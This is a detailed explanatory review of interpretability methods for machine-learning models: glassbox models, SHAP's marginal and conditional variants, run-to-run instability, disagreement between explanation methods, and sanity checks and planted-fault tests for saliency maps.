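The standard example in favor of glassbox models comes from a mid-1990s research project, which *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes and continues. The project's models predicted which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression.

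A less accurate system that learned readable rules then produced the strange rule that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit might have sent these patients home, where their risk would have been much higher.

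The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned to treat asthma as a sign of low risk, and they knew several ways to correct this. They still chose logistic regression, because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have received unusually aggressive care, and a network might then have treated pregnancy as a sign of low risk. Logistic regression had learned the same asthma pattern, but the researchers only had to change one number to correct it.

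Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a glassbox model on 14,199 patients from the project, using 46 features and ten pairs of features. It scored 0.857, ahead of boosted trees at 0.849 and logistic regression at 0.843. Its plots again showed the asthma pattern, along with lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patterns had the same cause. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary on the American Association for the Advancement of Science website, the 1990s rules had revealed nothing about chest pain or heart disease. Experts can delete a suspect term from a glassbox model or redraw its curve by hand.

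The plots can't show whether a pattern is a fault. In *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), a set of slides, Caruana notes that the unrepaired model, which learned that "asthma lowers risk", is a good one for a health insurer, which wants to predict what will happen to patients under their usual care. Someone has to know what the prediction is for and recognize when that pattern is dangerous.

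SHAP would probably have revealed the asthma pattern as well. On a boosted-tree model, its scores for asthma should be negative for most patients who have it, and a doctor could have asked the same question. The glassbox model's advantage is more that it is easier to correct and to inspect in full. A thousand trees contain no single asthma term to delete, so the hospital would have to change the data and retrain. The glassbox model also has only 56 terms, so a doctor can look at all of them, which largely addresses the worry about what else it has learned.

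That second advantage shrinks as models grow. Caruana and colleagues also trained a glassbox model to predict which patients would be back in the hospital within 30 days. It was practically as accurate as boosted trees (0.7833 versus 0.7835), but it had more than 4,000 terms. They illustrated it by showing the six most important terms for each of three patients.

### Testing behavior directly

Some critics would keep complicated models but examine them by running them again and seeing what they do. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues favor this approach in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). They proved that for many kinds of model, including neural networks, some attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at questions about the model's behavior. The result covers methods, such as SHAP, that have local accuracy, which Lundberg and Lee count as a virtue, and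 are linear, meaning that if one model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.

Suppose a rejected applicant asks whether a higher income would get them the loan. The SHAP value for income may not be a reliable guide, but the lender can change the income and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues found that repeated runs like this can outperform many more complicated attribution methods. They proved only that these methods can fail, however, and direct testing requires a question to test. In the case of the horse pictures, a heatmap led Lapuschkin and colleagues to ask whether the model was relying on the tag, and they tested this by pasting the tag onto a picture of a car.

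Galinkin (2022) concludes in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* that using today's popular explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, may be worse than not using them. People tend to defer to a model even when the explanation is wrong, so someone responsible for catching the model's mistakes may approve them instead.

### Models that simple ones cannot replace

The usual reply to Rudin is that no simple model works for some tasks. Ribeiro and colleagues argued this before Rudin's paper appeared, saying that a medical score with five to ten features may suit a hospital but that no model that small can handle text. Rudin allows that some applications may require a black box, but reports never having met a high-stakes one that did. Rudin had worked mainly in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, where much of the data comes in tables. Auditors also have to examine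 whatever model an organization already uses, and a bank that buys its model from a supplier may be unable to replace it with a glassbox one.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that an explanation can be useful without reproducing a model's reasoning. Doctors often explain their judgments in ways that don't match how they reached them, and patients and colleagues rely on those explanations anyway. Scientists also learn a lot from idealized models that are false in detail. The paper cites a study in which radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when they could see saliency maps, but it also cites one in which explanations made a team of people and AI perform worse. The argument is a good answer to the claim that approximate explanations are worthless, but it doesn't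 weaken Rudin's proposed rule, which applies only if an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

Language models used to be the clearest example of models that nobody could replace with interpretable ones. That became less certain when Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They compiled more than 33,000 concepts from the training text and added a layer that expresses the model's predictions as a sum of contributions from concepts. A user can see exactly how much each concept added to the score for a word, and can turn a concept up or down.

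Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark scores of similar-sized open models trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In experiments at different scales, the penalty from the added layer stayed small and did not grow. This is good evidence that language models don't have to be completely opaque. But part of each prediction goes through a remainder that the labeled concepts don't cover, and 33,000 concepts are too many for anyone to read through, unlike Rudin's three rules.

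### Where the views part

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much accuracy a hospital should give up to be able to check its model. Much of the rest is about five questions that evidence can help answer.

1. Do the scores mean what they seem to mean? Someone who sees income at the top of a chart is likely to conclude that a change in income would change the decision. If that often fails to follow, the mathematical case for SHAP is worth much less in practice.
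2. Do people rely on the charts too much? LIME lowered trust in the wolf classifier, while Kaur and colleagues saw over-trust. Both can be right if people notice an obvious absurdity, such as snow, and miss subtler ones.
3. Do explanations improve decisions? To find out, researchers have to include cases where the model is right as well as cases where it is wrong, because a tool that makes people doubt everything also does harm.
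4. Do the tools find real faults? The source tag on the horse pictures was real, and the snow behind the wolves was planted. Published successes can't show how many faults the same tools missed.
5. Does better design help? If people go on misreading charts after training and redesign, the case for avoiding post-hoc explanations gets stronger. But people can misread glassbox charts too, so replacing the model may not be enough.

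## Whether SHAP scores mean what they appear to mean

A reader who sees a long bar for income in a SHAP chart usually concludes that the model relies heavily on income. Whether that is right depends on how the library filled in absent features. It can do this in two main ways, and for the same model and person, one can give a feature a high score while the other gives it zero. A user who accepts the defaults may never learn which one produced the chart.

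The marginal version keeps the person's own values for the features in the set $S$ and takes the remaining values from people in the background data, whoever they are. The conditional version takes them only from people who match the person on the features in $S$:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=E\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=E\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x_S$ holds the person's values for the features in $S$, $X$ is a randomly chosen person, and $\bar S$ is the set of absent features. Suppose a loan applicant earns $20,000 and the absent feature is the size of their mortgage. The marginal version fills in mortgages from everyone, including millionaires, while the conditional version uses only the mortgages of people who earn $20,000.

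Many papers call the marginal version "interventional" and the conditional one "observational". *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) avoids the word "interventional" because the intervention changes only the model's inputs, not anything in the applicant's life. A real raise might also change how much the applicant borrows.

### One model, two sets of scores

Suppose a lender's model has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and its output is $x_1$. The second input is a protected attribute, such as sex, coded as 1 or −1. It equals $x_1$ for everyone in the data, and both inputs have a mean of 0. For an applicant with both inputs equal to 1, the output is 1 and the average output is 0, so the two SHAP values must add up to 1.

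| Features kept | Marginal expected output | Conditional expected output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only in the third row. With $x_2$ kept, the marginal version fills in $x_1$ from randomly chosen people, and the outputs average 0. The conditional version uses only people whose $x_2$ is 1, all of whom also have an $x_1$ of 1, so the expected output is 1.

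Under the marginal version, $x_1$ adds 1 whether it comes first or second, and $x_2$ never adds anything, so the SHAP values are (1, 0). Under the conditional version, whichever feature comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives (1/2, 1/2).

Both results are correct applications of the Shapley formula. An auditor can infer from the marginal values that the lender could scramble the column for $x_2$ without changing any output, and from the conditional values that anyone who knows an applicant's protected attribute can predict the output, in this case perfectly. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) points out that a feature the model never uses always scores zero under the marginal version, but can score above zero under the conditional version if it is correlated with a feature the model does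 use.

An auditor can draw the wrong conclusion from either set of values. They might clear the model because the protected attribute's marginal value is zero, even though the model gives everyone in one protected group a high score and everyone in the other a low one. They might also accuse the lender of using the protected attribute because the conditional values assign it half the credit, when deleting that column would change nothing. The conditional values would be the same if the model's output were $x_2$, or the average of the two inputs, because all three models treat every real applicant identically.

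The marginal version has a different weakness, which is that it tests the model on people who can't exist, such as someone with an $x_1$ of 1 and an $x_2$ of −1. That does no harm in the example. But consider a second model whose output is $4x_1-3x_2$. It also gives every real applicant a score of $x_1$. For a linear model, the marginal SHAP value of a feature is

$$\phi_i=\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$$

where $\beta_i$ is the feature's coefficient and $\mu_i$ its mean. The second model's SHAP values are therefore (4, −3). Two lenders could make exactly the same decisions about every applicant and show the auditor completely different charts.

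### Which version users get

*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of widely used implementations such as TreeSHAP default to the marginal version. For a tree that splits only on $x_1$, the rule TreeSHAP uses without background data also gives $x_2$ a score of zero. With either method, an auditor's SHAP plot of the lender's model would show no bar for the protected attribute.

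Sarpong and Commey credit Sundararajan and Najmi with cataloging four different Shapley values for explaining a model. In *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019), Sundararajan and Najmi also complain that it is not very clear what the fast method for trees assumes about the distribution of the features.

Experts disagree about whether the marginal or the conditional version is better. As Sarpong and Commey describe the dispute, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the marginal version for almost every use, because the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version for risk management, because the marginal one tests the model on cases that never occur and can give correlated features implausibly large scores.

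In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between marginal and conditional scores depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model on 25,535 people in a US health survey to predict who would die within five years. Its inputs were age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, so its marginal score was zero. When the researchers included it in a conditional explanation, it received a clear share of the credit, and the other features' scores shrank. Conditional scores therefore depend on which features the analyst lists. Chen and colleagues see this as a way to detect a model that relies indirectly on a sensitive attribute its makers left out, though they note that checking for correlations can also reveal such proxies.

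Their case for the marginal version uses loan data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They trained a logistic regression to predict default and ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value. Then they replaced up to ten features with their average values, one at a time in ranked order. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. But this result was almost guaranteed, because setting a feature to its mean in a logistic regression changes the log-odds by exactly the size of its marginal SHAP value, so no other ranking could have done better. It is also weak evidence of what would happen if applicants changed their actual finances, since changing one feature often changes others.

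Chen and colleagues' example for conditional SHAP values used real measurements of gene activity from leukemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a lasso model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking the genes by conditional SHAP values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values did. The conditional ranking makes sense if the goal is to find genes worth testing in a laboratory, since a gene the model left out may still be important. They got similar results with marginal values by switching to a model that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes. That took seconds, while estimating the conditional values took six hours.

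An auditor looking for discrimination often needs both versions, one to check whether the model uses the protected attribute and the other to check whether its outputs vary with that attribute anyway. The conditional version takes more work because it requires estimating how all the features vary together. Packages such as shapr do this, but *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* reports that neither shapr nor a newer package, xplainfi, provides confidence intervals with established guarantees for its conditional scores. The paper develops a method to supply them.

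### Explaining a model or explaining the world

In *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on a blog for Bank of England staff, Cickovic and Serafino tested whether popular methods can identify the features that matter most. They simulated two datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. In both, the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. The features were independent in one dataset and correlated in the other, with a median correlation of only about 0.20 but stronger correlations between some pairs.

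Cickovic and Serafino fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosting model and a neural network to each dataset, and applied four explanation methods to each model: SHAP, LIME, partial dependence plots and permutation importance. A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes as one feature varies. Permutation importance measures how much shuffling a feature's values reduces accuracy. They compared each method's ranking of the features with the ranking of the weights they had used to create the data, and repeated the experiment 500 times.

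With independent features, rank agreement for the top ten features was close to 1, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. With correlated features, the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs the agreement was negative. Often one of the three most important features dropped out of the top ten, while a feature with little or no effect moved up.

The test behind these poor figures compares the scores with the process that created the data, which the fitted models may not have learned correctly. It therefore doesn't measure how well the methods explain a model. Suppose two features are closely correlated and only one affects the outcome. A random forest will often split on the other one, because it predicts the outcome almost as well. The forest then depends on a feature that doesn't affect the outcome, and a chart that shows this explains the forest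 correctly but could still do badly on the test.

The linear regression's marginal SHAP values follow directly from its coefficients, so a poor ranking must come from the fitted coefficients or from differences in how widely the features vary. Cickovic and Serafino could have checked this by comparing the SHAP ranking with the fitted coefficients, but they report no such comparison. Their experiment shows that correlation can hide the real drivers of the outcome, which is a serious problem for anyone who reads a SHAP chart to learn why borrowers default. It does not support their conclusion that correlation can hide the real drivers of a model's behavior.

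Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, found 150 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME, 109 of them in top journals. In 42% of the 150, the researchers used the explanations to draw conclusions about the data rather than the model. One paper claimed that SHAP showed which smartphone features customers prefer.

Ragodos and colleagues tested SHAP and LIME on simulated data and found that the scores typically did not match the true effects, often not even in direction. The mismatch occurred even when the true relationship was linear, the features were independent and the model was accurate. Correlation between features made it worse but can't fully explain it.

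Much of the problem for SHAP comes from the $(x_i-\mu_i)$ term in the linear formula. Suppose every extra $1,000 of savings adds 2 points to a credit score, and the average applicant has $10,000. Savings would get a SHAP value of −12 for someone with $4,000, 0 for someone with $10,000 and +12 for someone with $16,000. Saving another $1,000 would add 2 points for all three, so a reader who takes the −12 to mean that saving lowers the score is wrong. Ragodos and colleagues suggest dividing each SHAP value by the feature's distance from its mean, which gives 2 for the first and last applicants. They found that this helps but doesn't fully solve the problem, and they recommend using explanations only to suggest hypotheses for other methods to test.

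This probably also explains why SHAP did so well on Cickovic and Serafino's independent features. Ranking the features over a whole dataset largely averages out each person's distance from the mean, but a chart for one person doesn't.

Cickovic and Serafino suggest grouping correlated features and giving each group one score. In the earlier example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ together would score 1 under both versions, so the disagreement would disappear. But an auditor couldn't tell from the combined score whether the model used the protected attribute.

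### Running the same explanation twice

A user who has settled on one version can still get a different ranking on a second run. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models on four datasets, explained each prediction five times with KernelSHAP, and compared every pair of runs. The model and the person stayed the same, but each run drew a new sample of 100 background rows, a size common in SHAP's own tutorials.

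The results were worst for a neural network trained on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers. The set of top three features changed in 49% of comparisons, and the top feature changed in 42.9%. For about two-thirds of the borrowers, the top feature differed among the five runs. The dataset has only ten features, so KernelSHAP could test all 1,024 subsets of them. The differences should therefore come from the background rows alone.

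On two much smaller datasets, one on German credit applicants and one on diabetes, the top three features changed in 28% and 30% of comparisons for the same type of network, but the top feature changed in only 4.4% and 5.9%. Most of the changes were therefore below first place, which matters less to someone who wants only the main reason for a decision.

The SHAP values changed very little between runs, but Hwang and colleagues suggest that many features had scores so close together that a small change was enough to reorder them. A user might notice from the lengths of the bars that the top few scores are nearly equal, but can't tell this from a list of "main reasons" alone.

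In the most striking example, the model rated a German applicant a bad credit risk with 94% probability. In one run, the top three features were the size of the loan, the number of existing loans and the length of the loan. In another, they were savings, the status of the checking account and credit history. The applicant would get completely different advice depending on the run. This case is unusual. For the median applicant in that dataset, three features stayed in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

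Using more background rows makes the top-ranked features more stable. On Give Me Some Credit, the top three changed in only 19% of comparisons when each run used 1,600 rows. But that requires running the model sixteen times as often as with 100 rows, and explaining 9,000 borrowers with 100 rows already took about 24 hours on one specialized processor.

Analysts can also use k-means to compress the background data into a few representative points. This made the rankings much steadier, but not necessarily better. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from those found with the full background in 89% of comparisons, versus only 6% with 100 random rows. Compression changes the group to which SHAP compares the borrower, so the steadier rankings may reflect a different comparison from the one made with the full background.

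Conditional SHAP values varied too. On the diabetes data, the top feature for one neural network changed in 5.2% of comparisons using conditional values and 7.1% using marginal values. TreeSHAP's marginal scores also depend on which background rows the user supplies. A user who fixes the random seed will get the same chart every time and may wrongly conclude that the ranking is certain. Hwang and colleagues recommend running the explanation several times and reporting how much each feature's rank changes.

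A model's owner can also deliberately manipulate feature attributions so that the chart hides a feature on which the model relies.

### How often methods disagree

Many practitioners try more than one explanation method on the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at three US technology and financial companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all of them thought scores from different methods were not directly comparable, so they looked at which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

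Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures of agreement. Suppose one method ranks a loan applicant's features as income (+), age (−), debt (+) and postal code (+), and another ranks them as income (−), debt (+), postal code (+) and age (−). The first four measures below compare the top three features. The last two compare how the methods order features the user has picked, here income, age and debt.

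| Measure | What it calculates | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features that appear in both lists | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | Share that appear in both lists at the same position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both lists with the same sign | 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and the same sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation between the two orders, from −1 to 1 | 0.5 |
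| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs that both methods put in the same order | 2/3 |

The researchers then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods on news sentences, photographs and two tabular datasets, one on criminal defendants with COMPAS scores and one on German credit applicants. On the COMPAS data, they trained a neural network to predict whether a defendant's score was high or low. For 14 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods ranked several defendants' features in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation).

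Feature agreement on the same data was somewhat higher, but it is a weak test there because the network had only seven features and the researchers compared the top five. Two top-five lists drawn at random would share 71% of their features on average.

The methods disagreed more on text. Krishna and colleagues compared the top 11 words in each news sentence, about a quarter of its length, and found that rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a feature agreement of 0.95 when they scored large regions of each picture. But when two of the gradient methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, scored individual pixels, their rankings had almost no correlation (0.001).

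Some of this disagreement is unavoidable, because the methods measure different things. In a linear model where a feature has a coefficient of 2, a value of 3 and a mean of 4, the gradient is 2, the rate at which the output rises with the feature. Gradient times input, another of the methods, gives 6. The marginal SHAP value is 2 × (3 − 4) = −2. All three numbers are correct, even though the SHAP value has the opposite sign. In Krishna and colleagues' tests, the plain gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input, but poorly with gradient times input. Disagreement therefore doesn't prove that either method has failed, but someone who treats all the charts as answers to "which features mattered?" will still be misled.

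### How data scientists choose between them

Krishna and colleagues also studied what people do when explanations conflict. They recruited 25 participants, 13 from universities and 12 from industry, and about half of the 25 had taken part in the interviews. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. Participants saw clear disagreement in 68% of their answers, but the researchers had picked pairs that disagreed strongly, so this figure does not measure how often explanations disagree in practice.

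When participants thought that two explanations disagreed, they could choose one or answer "it depends". They chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time when it was an option, and gradient times input only 7.0% of the time. Overall, they gave three main reasons for their choices. About a third of the time, they cited a method's theory or how recent its paper was. Almost as often, they preferred the explanation that matched their intuition. In 23% of cases, they said that LIME or SHAP suited tabular data.

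None of these reasons shows that the chosen chart described the network correctly. A quarter of the reasons for choosing KernelSHAP were about familiarity. Familiarity favors a library that is easy to install and appears in many tutorials, whether or not its scores answer the user's question.

Fourteen participants had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, such as favoring methods that were easy to implement or had well-documented packages. Five had no clear way to decide, and two proposed measuring how closely an explanation matches the model. Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of respondents used ad hoc rules or were uncertain, which is 12 of the 14. They also recruited through groups and mailing lists on explainable machine learning, so typical users may well have even less idea how to choose.

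Users who rely on a metric to choose between explanations still have to choose the metric. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* compares several for models that classify tabular data, and warns that having so many leaves users unclear about how to proceed. Krishna and colleagues suggest deciding what the explanation is for before choosing a method. An auditor who wants to know whether a model uses a protected attribute can then choose marginal SHAP values, or change that column and rerun the model, without deciding which of six charts looks most convincing.

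## Whether saliency maps and attention weights show what a model uses

Krishna and colleagues' participants often chose the explanation that matched their intuition. This habit is even riskier with images, because a saliency map can look right without depending on the model at all. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared several kinds of map with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image. An edge detector has no access to the classifier, yet its output looks strikingly like some saliency maps. If it outlined a bird in a photograph, a viewer who knew that the classifier had answered "bird" could easily take the outline for an explanation.

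### Scrambling the network

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two "sanity checks", both based on the fact that a network's weights hold everything it has learned. If the weights are replaced with random numbers, the network can no longer recognize birds, so a saliency map that shows what the network uses should change too.

For the first check, they took Inception v3, a widely used network that classifies photographs, and computed saliency maps for a set of pictures. They randomized the weights in the block of layers nearest the output, computed the maps again and measured how similar they were to the originals. They then randomized the next block as well, and continued through all 17 blocks until no trained weights remained. In another version, they randomized one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in the rest. They repeated the check on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits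 and pictures of clothes.

In the second check, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 0 might be labeled 7, and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of the wrong labels. This network could only guess the labels of new pictures. The researchers then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If the two networks' maps were the same, the maps could not explain how a picture relates to its label.

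| Method | How it makes the map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Takes the derivative of the class score for each pixel | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | Combines the outputs of the last convolutional layer, weighted by gradients, into a coarse heatmap | Passed |
| Guided backpropagation | Computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back | Failed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies the two previous maps together | Failed |
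| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Multiply gradients by the picture, or by its difference from a baseline | Mixed |

Guided backpropagation produced almost the same map no matter how much of the network was randomized. Its maps are also among the cleanest-looking, so people who choose a method by appearance may well prefer it. Adebayo and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that the method partly reconstructs the input image.

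The mixed results are a bigger problem for anyone who reads maps by eye. With gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the pixel ranking lost all correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, if the comparison took account of sign. But the bird was still visible after several more blocks had been randomized. These methods multiply gradients by the image itself, so some of the image always shows through. For example, if a white digit is on a black background whose pixels have the value 0, the product is 0 everywhere in the background, so only the digit can light up, even if the gradients are random.

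The architecture of an image network can also produce edges by itself. Adebayo and colleagues worked this out for a very small network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over a gray picture, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient of its output $l$ for the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1}a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}$$

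where $w_{km}$ are the nine numbers in the filter and $a$ is 1 wherever the filter's result is positive and 0 elsewhere. In an even patch of sky, the filter gives the same result at every position, so every pixel has the same gradient. At the border between sky and bird, the pattern of ones and zeros changes and so does the gradient. The map therefore shows the border even if the filter is random.

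Two later studies got similar results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that don't modify the gradients during backpropagation do respond to randomized weights. These methods include DeepLift SHAP, a fast SHAP variant for neural networks. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues repeated the first check on another network, VGG-16. Guided backpropagation again hardly responded to changes in the upper layers, and the same was true of some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind the Clever Hans heatmaps.

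### Objections to the sanity checks

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that a trained network and a random one may produce matching saliency maps because of the test images rather than a flaw in the method. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a correct map for the trained network should highlight the digit. A random network may also respond mostly to the digit, in which case the two maps would match even if the method worked perfectly.

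Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the correct saliency map for a trained network should differ from a random network's map. In one, they joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from a chosen group, which included espresso. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for a random one. It did as well as the plain gradient on all the new tasks. They conclude that the earlier checks, which compare maps from trained and random networks, may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

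Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) make two further objections in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Several of them had helped to develop layer-wise relevance propagation, some versions of which do badly on the first check, but their arguments don't depend on that. Their first objection is that a method can pass by producing noise. Maps are often compared using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated noise. A method that put random dots on the picture would draw a completely different map after each randomization and get an almost perfect result. Gradient maps are noisy, which may partly explain why they do so well.

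Binder and colleagues' second objection to the sanity check is that randomizing the top layers of a network leaves the lower layers intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't use it, so an accurate map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomization. Many modern networks also have connections that carry signals around each layer. When they randomized a layer of one such network, its class scores remained clearly correlated with the originals, so an accurate map would also have had to stay similar. They also blurred pictures region by region, following each map's ranking, and measured how the model's output changed. By this measure, guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation did much better than the gradient methods that beat them on the sanity check.

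The second objection can't fully defend guided backpropagation, because its maps of ordinary photographs stayed the same even when every layer was random. Someone debugging a photograph classifier still has good reason to avoid it. But passing the randomization test means much less than failing it, because a pass shows only that a map depends on the network somehow, which can be true of noise too.

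### Planted faults

A more practical test is to plant a fault in a model and see whether the maps reveal it. In a 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell the birds from the dogs. The network classified 97% of empty backgrounds as if the animals were there, so it had learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task.

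All 15 attribution methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, put weight on the background. The maps closely resembled those for the background alone, with SSIM scores from 0.78 to 0.98. They were less similar to an ideal map that marked only the background, with 13 methods scoring between 0.44 and 0.70 and two variants of the gradient scoring below 0.1. A user could probably have seen that something was wrong with most of the maps, but not that the model did not use the animal.

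The maps did not help find mislabeled data. The researchers flipped 10% of the training labels and compared each mislabeled picture's map with its map from a network trained on the correct label. The two maps were similar, with structural similarity (SSIM) scores from 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 means identical. This is unsurprising because a map marks locations in the picture, and a dog labeled "bird" still has its features in the same places.

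Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people, more than 80% of whom had experience with machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. Participants saw photographs, the predicted breeds and one of three kinds of map, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. They firmly rejected models that had random weights in the last layer or had been trained on random labels. They said this was because the predicted breeds were wrong, and rarely cited the maps. That is sensible, because clearly wrong predictions are enough reason to reject a model without a map.

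The shortcut model is the fairer test of the maps. Each breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles, and participants saw the model on pictures with those same backgrounds, where the predicted breeds would have given little away. These were the average ratings:

| Map shown | Sound model | Shortcut model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

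The researchers stress that participants did not convincingly reject the shortcut model, but with two of the three maps its rating fell by at least 1.5 points, which suggests that those maps helped. There was no group without maps, so the odd backgrounds alone might have made people suspicious. But then the ratings should have fallen with Integrated Gradients as well, and participants who saw those maps rated the shortcut model slightly higher than the sound one.

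*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 attribution methods from the Captum library on smaller faults. The researchers trained networks to give a wrong answer whenever a picture contained a certain patch. A smiley emoji, for example, made one network answer "bullfrog" 96% of the time. The patch covered about 8% of the picture and could appear anywhere. They gave each method 100 pictures with patches and measured, pixel by pixel, how well its map matched the patch's location.

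Only occlusion consistently beat an edge detector. Occlusion covers one part of the picture at a time and records how much the output changes, so it is close to testing the model's behavior directly. Five other methods, including the plain gradient, LIME and one way of estimating Shapley values, beat the edge detector modestly on average. The other ten, including KernelSHAP, did not. Matching pixel by pixel is a strict standard, since a map that highlighted only the smiley's eyes would score poorly even though it would show a person where to look. But the methods had a large advantage because every picture they received contained the patch.

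### Faults that nobody suspects

An auditor usually doesn't know which fault to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using dog pictures and X-rays of hands and knees. The hand model sorted children into five age groups by bone development. The researchers added a hospital tag to the training X-rays of the pre-puberty group. They counted a model as faulty if adding the tag to X-rays from other groups changed its answer to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it did so less than 10% of the time.

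They scored each comparison with SSIM, treating 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. For the hand X-rays the results were:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model on tagged X-rays, against a map marking only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound model on tagged X-rays, against the same map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
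| Faulty model against sound model, both on untagged X-rays | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

All four methods marked the tag when the model relied on it (first row), but this is much less reassuring because they also marked it when the model ignored it (second row). On the dog pictures, the plain gradient marked the tag slightly better for the model that ignored it (0.76) than for the one that relied on it (0.71). A bright tag in those maps would have given an auditor no real evidence that the model relied on it.

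The third row represents an auditor who has only untagged X-rays. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not warn this auditor. That seems right for guided backpropagation, because the two models' maps were very similar. For the other methods, the similarity was weak by the researchers' own standard, so the fault may have changed the maps, but it is hard to tell without knowing how much the maps of two sound models differ. Even if it did, an auditor normally has no sound version of the model for comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may reveal unsuspected shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task.

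Saliency maps did worst when the shortcut was hard to see. When the researchers trained other models to rely on a blurred background, the maps' similarity to the ideal map was only 0.13 to 0.21, even on blurred hand X-rays.

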